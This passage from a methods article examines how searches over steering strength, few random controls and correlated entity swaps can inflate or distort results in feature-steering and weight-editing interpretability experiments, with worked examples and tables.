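and the next run uses 80% of this value, rounded down. For Indiana to Arkansas, $a$ is 0.374 and $b$ is 5.09, so $M_{\text{crit}}$ is 18.5 and the next multiplier is 14. The swap is known to work at 5, but nothing shows that it works at 14. For Hawaii to Oklahoma, $b$ is already 13.7, so the procedure gives up without another run.

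The evidence for the limit is thin. All 7 hits in the 30 observations were among the 19 with a KL divergence below 12, which would happen about 2.5% of the time if hits had nothing to do with KL. But Birardi and Paulo don't report testing the limit on other swaps, and zero hits in the other 11 observations is compatible with a true hit rate above 20%.

A veto can also bias the comparison, because random sets get fewer tries if they exceed 12 nats more often than labelled ones. The experimenter should at least count every vetoed swap as a miss, much as Zhang and colleagues keep their failed KL matches in the record. It would be better to also run a sample of the vetoed random sets, to check that the limit holds for them.

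### What the search added

The table shows hit rates before and after the search. In the random column, a pair counts as a hit if any of its three random sets hit.

| Domain | Labelled, all three groups | Labelled, best of seven combinations | Random, best of three sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| USA | 31.4% → 43.1% | 69.8% → 72.8% | 0.20% → 0.69% |
| Books | 6.7% → 15.6% | 76.7% → 77.8% | 0% → 0% |
| Products | 23.5% → 25.8% | 41.7% → 41.7% | 1.52% → 7.58% |
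| Paintings | 4.4% → 11.1% | 13.3% → 18.9% | 0% → 1.11% |

Products shows why the control needs its own search. The search raised the random result from 2 of 132 pairs to 10, but did not improve the best labelled result. If Birardi and Paulo had tuned only the labelled sets, they would have reported a hit rate 27 times as high as the random one. With both tuned, it is 5.5 times as high.

The eight new random hits in Products all came at low multipliers, where the amplified features add little, so some of them may have come from the ablation. Once the ablation has removed the original founder, the model may name another famous one, who will sometimes be the target. Checking whether the hits share a few famous targets would test this explanation.

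### How much can the best of several tries inflate a hit rate?

Suppose each try hits with probability $q$, independently of the others. All $n$ tries miss with probability $(1-q)^n$, so the probability of at least one hit is

$$P_n = 1 - (1-q)^n$$

With $q = 0.05$, this gives 26% for six tries and 51% for fourteen. A method with a 5% chance of success per try can therefore appear to work half the time if the experimenter reports only the best result for each pair.

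Real tries aren't independent, because the same features at multipliers of 4 and 5 will usually produce similar text. If every try has the same probability $q$, then $P_n$ is between $q$ and $nq$, however the tries are related. For six tries at 5% each, $P_6$ is between 5% and 30%.

The inflation is much smaller if the experimenter chooses one strength for all the pairs. Suppose six strengths each have a true hit rate of 5%, and the experimenter tests each on the same number of independent pairs. With 90 pairs, the best of the six observed averages is typically about 8%, and with 2,450 pairs it is below 6%. Choosing the best strength separately for each pair gives a hit rate of 26% in both cases. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026) similarly finds only small positive gaps after 30 random tries on the test set in ordinary machine learning.

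### Are the two sides symmetric?

Birardi and Paulo's comparison gives the labelled side more candidates than the random side, although they describe it as symmetric because they keep the best result for each pair on both sides. The labelled side has 14 candidates (seven combinations of feature groups, each with and without tuning), while the random side has six (three sets, each with and without tuning). If each candidate independently had a 5% chance of a hit, this difference alone would produce hit rates of 51% for the labelled side and 26% for the random side.

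To see whether the difference in the number of candidates could explain the actual gap, we can estimate what the random result would have been with fourteen candidates instead of six. If the candidates are independent and each has the same success rate, the estimate is $1-(1-R)^{14/6}$, where $R$ is the random result with six candidates.

| Domain | Random, six candidates | Expected with fourteen | Labelled, fourteen candidates |
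|---|---|---|---|
| USA | 0.7% | 1.6% | 72.8% |
| Books | 0% | 0% | 77.8% |
| Products | 7.6% | 16.8% | 41.7% |
| Paintings | 1.1% | 2.6% | 18.9% |

For USA, the extra candidates can't explain the gap, whichever of the two conflicting random rates (0.7% or 4.6%) is right. Even at the higher rate, fourteen independent candidates would reach only 48%, far below 72.8%. At the default strength, three random sets at that rate could together hit at most 13.8% of pairs, while a single labelled set hit 31.4%.

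In Books, the labelled result also doesn't depend on choosing the best combination for each pair, because using only the book and author groups for all 90 pairs gave 66.7% at the default strength. Zero hits in 90 pairs is compatible with a true random rate of up to about 3%, but even that rate would give only 7 or 8% with fourteen candidates.

The random control succeeds most often on Products, with ten hits in 132 pairs. This is compatible with a true rate of up to about 13%, which would become roughly 28% with fourteen candidates. The labelled result is higher, but extra tries could explain a substantial part of the gap.

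The result for paintings is the least certain because it rests on only 17 labelled hits and one random hit. If the true random rate were about 6%, the upper end of the plausible range, fourteen candidates would give 13%, which is not far below the labelled 18.9%.

A comparison that favours the random sets also shows that extra tries explain only part of the labelled side's advantage. When the labelled side always used all three groups, it had two candidates, with and without tuning, against six for the random side. It still had more hits in every domain, although in Paintings it had only 10 pairs against one.

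The seven labelled combinations also varied in size, so the search could drop features that interfered and reduce the total amount of steering. It could not do this for the random control, because all three random sets were as large as the full labelled set.

### When the control inherited the labels

An uneven search can also make a control look too good. This happened in the first version of the Dallas experiment, where the most influential features inherited the group labels and the seven combinations. The table compares those results with the ones Birardi and Paulo obtained after removing the labels and combinations. The last column shows the calculated result of seven independent tries at the single-group rate.

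| Target features | With labels and seven combinations | As one unlabelled group | Seven tries at the single-group rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 21 | 63% | 6% | 36% |
| Top 100 | 69% | 12% | 60% |
| Top 200 | 82% | 2% | 13% |

Seven tries could account for most of the original score with the top 100 features, even if the labels contributed nothing, but for very little of it with the top 200. The labels may have mattered more with the top 200, but the size of the push may have too. Each of the seven combinations would have used only some of the 200 features, which makes overshoot less likely.

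The corrected version may be too strict on the control, because the labelled side kept its seven combinations. The shuffled-label control failed, which suggests that trying seven combinations isn't enough by itself. But that control amplified only 3.4 features on average, so its failure doesn't show what seven combinations would do with a larger set.

### What if the search stopped at suppression?

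If the search stopped as soon as the source answer disappeared, almost every set would pass. For Paintings, the default suppression rates are 37.8% for labelled sets and 74.4% for random sets. With six independent tries at those rates, 94% of labelled sets and more than 99.9% of random sets would pass, so even a large difference between the two kinds of set would be nearly invisible.

The search would also often stop at its first multiplier, 0.1, where the target features contribute almost nothing but the ablation is at full strength. Success at 0.1 would therefore provide no evidence about the target features.

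The search that Birardi and Paulo actually ran avoids this problem because it stops only at a hit. The random sets' suppression rates changed little after the search, rising from 83.4% to 84.1% in the USA domain and falling by 2 to 6 points in the others. These later rates come from runs selected for how well the target did, so they aren't estimates of how easily a random set can remove the source answer.

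An experimenter studying suppression could instead vary the ablation multiplier and record the weakest intervention that removes the answer. If the labelled features need a much weaker intervention than random ones, that is evidence that the labelled features carry the answer, even if a strong enough intervention on either set removes it.

### A fairer search

A fair search runs the same tests on each random set as on the labelled set. If the labelled side has seven combinations and seven strengths, each combination needs a random counterpart of the same size, tested at the same seven strengths. That makes 49 runs on each side. A second random set gets its own 49 runs and its own score. Taking the best result across several random sets has no equivalent on the labelled side, which has only one set of labels.

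If the two sides have already had different numbers of tries, the experimenter can still compare them at an equal number. *Show Your Work* (2019) proposes reporting the expected best result as a function of the number of tries. For a pair with $B$ runs, of which $H$ were hits, the expected result for $n$ tries drawn at random from those runs, with repeats allowed, is

$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{H}{B}\right)^n$$

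Averaging this over all pairs gives a curve for each side. The calculation needs the results of every run, so it isn't possible if the search stopped at the first hit.

The feature and the random control also need the same stopping rule, preferably one that accidental hits can't satisfy. The search in *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (2026) stops early only if the output scores at least 90 for the intended trait and at least 75 for coherence. A similar condition would exclude a garbled continuation that happens to contain part of a state capital's name.

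The most effective protection is to choose the strength on one set of data and measure the effect on another. *How Far Can You Steer?* does this for 109 steering settings and never changes a strength after seeing the test results. The average gain was 0.125 on the data used to choose the strengths and 0.124 on the new data, so the selection caused almost no inflation in this case. However, the random directions were not searched separately, because their strength was set to match the steering vector's.

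*Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) steers models away from or towards sycophancy and picks the strength at which a vector's effect differs most from the average effect of ten random vectors at the same strength. Choosing the strength this way would exaggerate the difference if the same questions were also used for the test, so the study fixes the strength before testing. However, between 12 and 15% of the test questions had also been used in tuning.

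Entity swaps need a careful data split, because dividing the pairs at random would put the same states in both halves. Splitting the states into 25 for tuning and 25 for testing gives 600 pairs in each half, but halving Books the same way would leave only 20 pairs in each. Birardi and Paulo observe that the best combination of groups depends mostly on the target state, so it might be better to choose the combination and strength for each target using some of the source states, and then test them on the others. Rerunning the final setting with a new random seed would also be a useful check, because the experimenters sampled the text with one fixed seed and some rescued hits may have been lucky samples.

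Publishing the result at every strength lets readers compare the chosen and random directions across the whole range. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) does this with 2,400 outputs from an OLMo model, covering six strengths and four conditions: no steering, steering either way along the chosen direction, and steering along one random direction. At the two highest strengths, the random direction lowered the study's "social" measure by 6.6 and 7.8 percentage points. Relative to the random direction, the chosen direction moved the measure up 24 points and down 18 at the lower of these strengths, and up 34 and down 25 at the higher. A test at a single low strength could have missed both the random direction's effect and most of the chosen direction's.

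## Which measurements and how many random draws separate a specific effect from disruption?

A fair search still needs a definition of success. Suppressing the source answer is a poor criterion because random features often do it too. Some tests based on the target answer are also flawed, because a disrupted model can pass them. The number of random sets also matters, because a labelled set may beat three random ones by chance.

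### Two swaps with the same suppression

Suppose a model has a vocabulary of only five tokens, and two swaps from Indiana to Minnesota both lower the logit of "Indianapolis" from 8 to 2. One swap redirects the model to Saint Paul, and the other only disrupts it. The logits are invented.

| Token | No intervention | Specific swap | Disruptive swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indianapolis (source) | 8 | 2 | 2 |
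| Saint (target) | 3 | 8 | 4 |
| Columbus | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| the | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Tuesday | 0 | 0 | 8 |

Both swaps produce the same five values in a different order, so every measurement of the source answer comes out the same.

| Measurement | No intervention | Specific swap | Disruptive swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit of the source | 8 | 2 | 2 |
| Log-probability of the source | −0.07 | −6.07 | −6.07 |
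| Rank of the source | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| Logit of the target | 3 | 8 | 4 |
| Target's margin over the other capitals | −5 | +3 | +2 |
| Target's margin over all tokens | −5 | +3 | −4 |
| Target is the model's answer | no | yes | no |
| KL divergence (nats) | 0 | 5.5 | 5.8 |
| KL divergence among the three other tokens | 0 | 0 | 6.1 |

In both swaps, the target's logit rises and overtakes the source's. In the disruptive swap, "Saint" has a higher logit than both other capitals, because the disruption lowered "Columbus" too. But the model would answer "Tuesday", and an experimenter who compared only the capitals would miss this.

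Birardi and Paulo saw a similar result when they replaced Utah with Iowa. The target, Des Moines, reached a margin of +14 over the other capitals and ranked above them at the first generated token, but the model produced rambling text about Utah that never mentioned Des Moines.

Checking whether the target answer appears in the text avoids this problem, but it gives no credit for a near miss and depends on how the experimenters match strings. In the 30 USA runs on which Birardi and Paulo based their proposed KL limit, the scoring rule counted three correct answers as misses, for example because the model wrote "St. Paul" instead of "Saint Paul".

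The full KL divergence is almost the same for both swaps, but the divergence among the three other tokens separates them completely. Leaving out the answers was a bad way to match the strength of two interventions because it gives a perfectly specific swap a strength of zero, but zero is the right result for detecting side effects. In a real model, amplifying Minnesota's features would probably also make "Minneapolis" more likely, so a specific effect can also change tokens other than the two answers. The experimenter should choose the unrelated tokens before seeing the results.

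### Four outcome classes

Birardi and Paulo also sort swaps by what happens to the source and target logits at the first generated token. They use four classes:

| Class | Target's logit | Source's logit | Order |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Rises | Falls | Target overtakes source |
| C | Falls | Falls | Target overtakes source |
| D | Falls | Falls | Source stays ahead |
| E | Hardly changes | Falls | Not part of the definition |

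They treat class A as clean redirection and class D as disruption. The table shows how often each occurred. The labelled default column uses all three feature groups at the default strength, and the labelled best column uses the best combination of groups for each pair. The random column uses the best of three random sets after the search over strengths.

| Domain | A, labelled default | A, labelled best | A, random | D, labelled default | D, labelled best | D, random |
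|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| USA | 8.9% | 34.9% | 15.3% | 19.4% | 9.1% | 38.7% |
| Books | 38.8% | 62.1% | 26.7% | 3.3% | 3.3% | 34.4% |
| Products | 56.8% | 62.1% | 28.8% | 2.3% | 2.3% | 18.9% |
| Paintings | 17.8% | 47.8% | 16.7% | 6.7% | 2.2% | 36.7% |

Class D separates random sets from labelled ones better than class A does. Even though the random sets had extra tries, their results fell into class D about twice as often as the labelled default's in the USA domain, and more than five times as often in the other three. In class A, the random sets did better than the labelled default in the USA domain and about as well in Paintings.

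Class A also doesn't guarantee a successful swap. In Books, 24 of the 90 random results were in class A, and none was a hit. The invented disruptive swap belongs to class A too, since its target rises from 3 to 4 while its source falls from 8 to 2.

A uniform drop in the logits can also move a swap from class A to class C, even though it doesn't change the probabilities. If we subtract 6 from every logit after the specific swap above, the target goes from 3 to 2 instead of from 3 to 8. The swap is then classed as C, although the model would still answer "Saint". Birardi and Paulo describe C as the largest and most ambiguous class for the labelled sets, and some of the swaps in it may be ordinary redirections with a common downward shift. Subtracting the average logit over the vocabulary before classifying would remove this problem.

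### A signal that worked in only one domain

Birardi and Paulo looked for further signals within class C. One was target recovery, meaning that the target's logit exceeds its unperturbed value at some point in the generated text. In the USA domain, 92% of the labelled swaps in class C recovered, compared with 29% of the random ones. In an earlier version of the analysis, they used target recovery as a primary measure of whether a label was right.

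They then tried to replicate the result on Books, where the rates were 92% for the labelled set and 89% for random sets. The labelled rate was the same as on state capitals, but now almost any random set passed too. If they had tested only state capitals, target recovery would have looked like one of the best measurements.

They suggest that random recovery is easy in Books because there are few possible answers and the authors are very distinct. The number of answers probably doesn't explain it, since the test compares the target's logit only with its own baseline. The use of ten generated positions may matter more. The logit needs to exceed its baseline at only one of them, and a disruption that changes the text also changes how well an author's name fits as the next word. It is unclear whether this happens more in Books than in the USA domain.

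*DV-Lens* (Cui, Yu and colleagues, 2026) had a similar problem with a measure that offers many chances to pass. The study edited the weights of 21 language models to remove, add or swap ten factual concepts. On one measure, an edit succeeded if at least one token of the answer moved in the intended direction at any of several positions. At the best settings, adding a concept succeeded in all 210 cases. On a stricter measure, which required the intended answer to appear in the text, the best result for adding a concept was 28 of 66.

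### The margin and its maximum

After the failure of target recovery, Birardi and Paulo preferred measures of size to yes-or-no signals. Their main one is the target's margin over the strongest other answer in the dataset, taken at whichever of the ten positions it is highest. The averages are:

| Domain | Labelled, default | Random, default | Random, after search | Labelled, best of fourteen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
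| USA | +2.86 | −2.31 | −1.23 | +6.15 |
| Books | +6.70 | −0.73 | +0.19 | +10.38 |
| Products | +3.46 | +0.14 | +1.17 | +5.42 |
| Paintings | +1.50 | +0.12 | +1.27 | +3.45 |

Searching over six tries for the random sets, while keeping the labelled features at their default, reduces the gap to 4.1 logits for USA, 6.5 for Books, 2.3 for Products and 0.2 for Paintings. This comparison favours the random sets, because the labelled features get only one try. When the labelled features get their fourteen tries too, the gaps grow to between 2.2 and 10.2 logits. The labelled features have a clear advantage in USA and Books either way. In Paintings, the gap ranges from almost nothing to about 2 logits, depending on which side has more tries.

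The target's rank followed a similar pattern. At the default strength, its median rank with labelled features was 5 in USA, 17 in Books and 26 in Products, but 70 in Paintings. With random sets, the median rank was never better than 196.

Taking the maximum over positions can also reward disruption. Suppose the target's margin varies independently from position to position, with a normal distribution of mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. The expected maximum over ten positions is

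$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max_{i \le 10} m_i\big] \approx \mu + 1.54\,\sigma$$

With a mean of −3, this is about −1.5 if the standard deviation is 1, and about +3.2 if it is 4. A set that makes the logits more erratic can therefore get a positive score even though it doesn't favour the target on average. The margins at neighbouring positions aren't independent, so the true increase is probably smaller.

A high margin in a single swap is weak evidence of clean redirection, because badly disrupted swaps can also have very high margins. The Ohio–Oklahoma swap that began with "AddTagHelper" missed its target but scored +13.3. A swap from Minnesota to Florida scored +16.1 because "Tallahassee" briefly became likely at a later position. Birardi and Paulo list it as a success, even though the text began with an incoherent "Beach". By comparison, a clean success, from Denver to Lansing, scored +17.5.

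An experimenter could avoid the maximum by measuring the margin at the first position where the answer belongs and comparing the target with the whole vocabulary. Subtracting the unperturbed run's margin would also correct for targets that were already close to being the top prediction.

### How small can a p-value be?

Suppose an experimenter has a good measurement and finds that the labelled set beats all $n$ random sets. If the labelled set were just another draw from the same pool, each of the $n+1$ sets would have the same chance of coming first. The labelled set would win by luck with probability $1/(n+1)$, apart from ties. More generally, the randomisation p-value is

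$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{\text{random sets that do at least as well}\}}{n+1}$$

The 1 in the numerator counts the labelled set itself. Without it, a labelled set that beat a single random one would get a p-value of zero. The smallest possible values are:

| Random draws | Smallest p-value |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 0.17 |
| 19 | 0.05 |
| 20 | 0.048 |
| 99 | 0.01 |

Three draws can't establish that one labelled set is special, however large the difference. If the experimenter tests many sets, even 20 draws may be too few. The private-data study by Lee and colleagues had 36 cases. To keep the chance of any false success to at most 5% with a Bonferroni correction, each case would need a p-value of at most 0.05/36, which takes at least 719 draws.

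A small p-value is evidence only that the labelled set differs from the random ones. If the labelled set perturbs the model more strongly, that could explain the difference. Randomised models can also supply the null hypothesis. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends applying the same method to a network with the same architecture but random weights, and testing whether the finding in the trained network stands out from the results on the random one. This test suits labels and circuits better than swaps, which need the model to give a correct answer that the swap can remove.

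### Five random edits

Lazaridis, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?*, show what five random draws can and can't establish. Google's Gemma 4 models sometimes get stuck while writing long lists. When asked to list the 88 constellations, the E2B model got most of the first 47 right and then wrote "Volans" 41 times. Lazaridis and colleagues looked for small weight changes that prevent such loops. They changed two neurons in E2B, three in E4B and 1,062 in the 31B model. In the 26B model, they switched off three "experts", alternative blocks that the model chooses between.

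For each model, they also made five random edits of the same kind and size in the same layers. They tested every edit on six new prompts with eight random seeds each, with and without the model's "thinking" mode, in which it reasons before it answers. The table shows the number of loops in 48 texts, and the last column gives the result of the formula above.

| Model and mode | Unedited | Chosen edit | Random edits (range) | Random edits with no more loops | p-value |
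|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| E2B, thinking | 0 | 1 | 0–2 | 4 of 5 | 0.83 |
| E2B, no thinking | 6 | 0 | 3–5 | 0 of 5 | 0.17 |
| E4B, thinking | 9 | 2 | 4–8 | 0 of 5 | 0.17 |
| E4B, no thinking | 9 | 0 | 7–10 | 0 of 5 | 0.17 |
| 26B, thinking | 5 | 2 | 1–4 | 2 of 5 | 0.50 |
| 26B, no thinking | 4 | 4 | 2–5 | 4 of 5 | 0.83 |
| 31B, thinking | 13 | 3 | 5–11 | 0 of 5 | 0.17 |
| 31B, no thinking | 0 | 0 | 0–1 | 4 of 5 | 0.83 |

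In four of the eight settings, every random edit reduced the number of loops. A comparison with the unedited model alone would therefore overstate the specific effect of the chosen edits. In the 26B model with thinking, the number of loops fell from 5 to 2 with the chosen edit and to an average of 2.4 with the random edits.

The chosen edit beat all five random ones in four of the eight settings. If the settings were independent, this would happen by chance about 3% of the time. But the two modes of each model share the same edits, so there are only four separate comparisons. Lazaridis and colleagues accept that five draws are too few for a proper randomisation test. In two of the other four settings, the unedited model had no loops to remove, so only the 26B results are evidence against the selection method.

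In E2B with thinking, the chosen edit was also more disruptive than the random ones on one measure of side effects. It reduced the number of texts that ended naturally from 44 to 33, while the random edits reduced it to an average of 42.

### One random edit per case

Cui and colleagues used only one random draw per case, but they had thousands of cases. Their method estimates which words each column of a weight matrix promotes, taking later layers into account. They then edited the columns most closely related to a concept. For the control, they chose the same number of other columns with similar norms from the same matrices and changed them in a random direction by the same total amount.

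The chosen edits succeeded in 30.8% of cases on average and the random ones in 3.1%. When the edits covered all types of weight matrix together, the rates were 49.5% and 3.3%. With only one random draw per case, no individual case can have a p-value below 0.5. The average is much more reliable, because each case has its own random edit and a few unusual draws hardly affect it. Cui and colleagues still call the control a reference and note that they didn't measure how much the result varies between repeated draws.

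For edits that remove a concept, success means the original answer no longer appears. The 3.3% success rate is an average over removing, adding and swapping, so random removals can't have succeeded in more than about 10% of cases. Random edits of matched size therefore don't always suppress the answer as readily as the random sets did in the entity swaps.

The success rule is lenient, however. Before the edit, one model answered that the Grand Mosque of Paris was in the 10th arrondissement of "Paris, France". After the edit, the model still named the 10th arrondissement but left out "Paris, France", and this counted as removing France.

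The control also randomizes both the columns and the direction at once. Adding the concept's direction to random columns would show whether the choice of columns matters. Cui and colleagues also chose the strength of each edit by its effect on the same ten concepts, and reused that strength for the random edits.

### Random draws and prompts

Two kinds of sampling affect these comparisons. Another random set might do better or worse than the ones the experimenter drew, and the same set might behave differently on other prompts. Suppose an experimenter tests $R$ random sets on the same $P$ prompts. If the average effect varies between sets with standard deviation $\sigma_R$ and between prompts with standard deviation $\sigma_P$, the standard error of the overall average is roughly

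$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma_R^2}{R} + \frac{\sigma_P^2}{P}}$$

If $\sigma_R = 3$ and $\sigma_P = 2$ logits, three random sets on 1,000 prompts give a standard error of 1.73 logits. Thirty sets on 100 prompts take the same number of runs but give a standard error of 0.58 logits. Adding prompts to the first design would hardly help, since almost all the uncertainty comes from having only three sets.

The private-data study used the same three isotropic directions for all 450 contexts of a case. Birardi and Paulo instead drew three new random sets for each pair of entities. Three sets are too few to judge one pair, but the average for the USA domain covers 7,350 draws. The larger uncertainty in that average comes from the choice of states.

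Lazaridis and colleagues measured how much the choice of prompts matters. They first resampled individual texts, treating each as independent. For E4B, the edit reduced the loop rate by 16.7 percentage points (95% interval 8.3 to 25.0). When they instead resampled the six prompts, and the seeds within each prompt, the interval widened to between −2.1 and 49.0, so the edit may have no effect on prompts of this kind in general. The prompt-level interval includes zero for all four models, although the reduction across the models together remains above zero.

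The choice of components can be just as unstable. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2025) reports that a component's measured causal effect varies strongly between inputs, and that small changes to the data or settings can produce very different circuits. Lazaridis and colleagues found similar instability when they ranked E4B's neurons on different looping texts from the same prompt. The rankings had an average correlation of only 0.06, and the top hundred neurons overlapped by about 10%. A random control can't measure this instability because it holds the chosen set fixed. To measure it, the experimenter would have to repeat the selection on new prompts.

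### Why 2,450 swaps aren't 2,450 experiments

Each of the 50 states is the source in 49 swaps and the target in another 49. A swap from Indiana to Minnesota shares at least one state with 193 other swaps. If the features for Minnesota are badly chosen, all 49 swaps to Minnesota may fail for the same reason. Birardi and Paulo report that a few states almost never work as targets.

A standard correction shows how much this could matter. If $\rho$ is the correlation between the outcomes of two swaps with the same target, the effective number of independent swaps is about

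$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{2450}{1 + 48\rho}$$

| Correlation $\rho$ | Effective number of swaps | 95% margin on a hit rate of 31.4% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,450 | ±1.8 points |
| 0.1 | 422 | ±4.4 points |
| 0.3 | 159 | ±7.2 points |
| 1 | 50 | ±12.9 points |

The true correlation is unknown, and the formula ignores swaps that share a source. But even with 50 independent swaps, the default hit rates of 31.4% for labelled sets and 4.6% for random ones would be clearly different. The nine-point difference in suppression rates is less certain, because with 50 independent swaps on each side its margin of error would be about 13 points. Comparing the two sets on the same states would narrow that margin.

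Resampling whole states, and keeping every swap between the states drawn, would give a more realistic interval and correct the p-values. For the comparison with influence-matched features in Books, Birardi and Paulo give a p-value of about $3 \times 10^{-20}$, which treats all 90 pairs as independent even though they come from only ten characters. If the labelled features did better for every character as a target, a sign test with one result per character would give $(1/2)^{10}$, or about 0.001. That is still good evidence, and about as strong as ten characters can provide.
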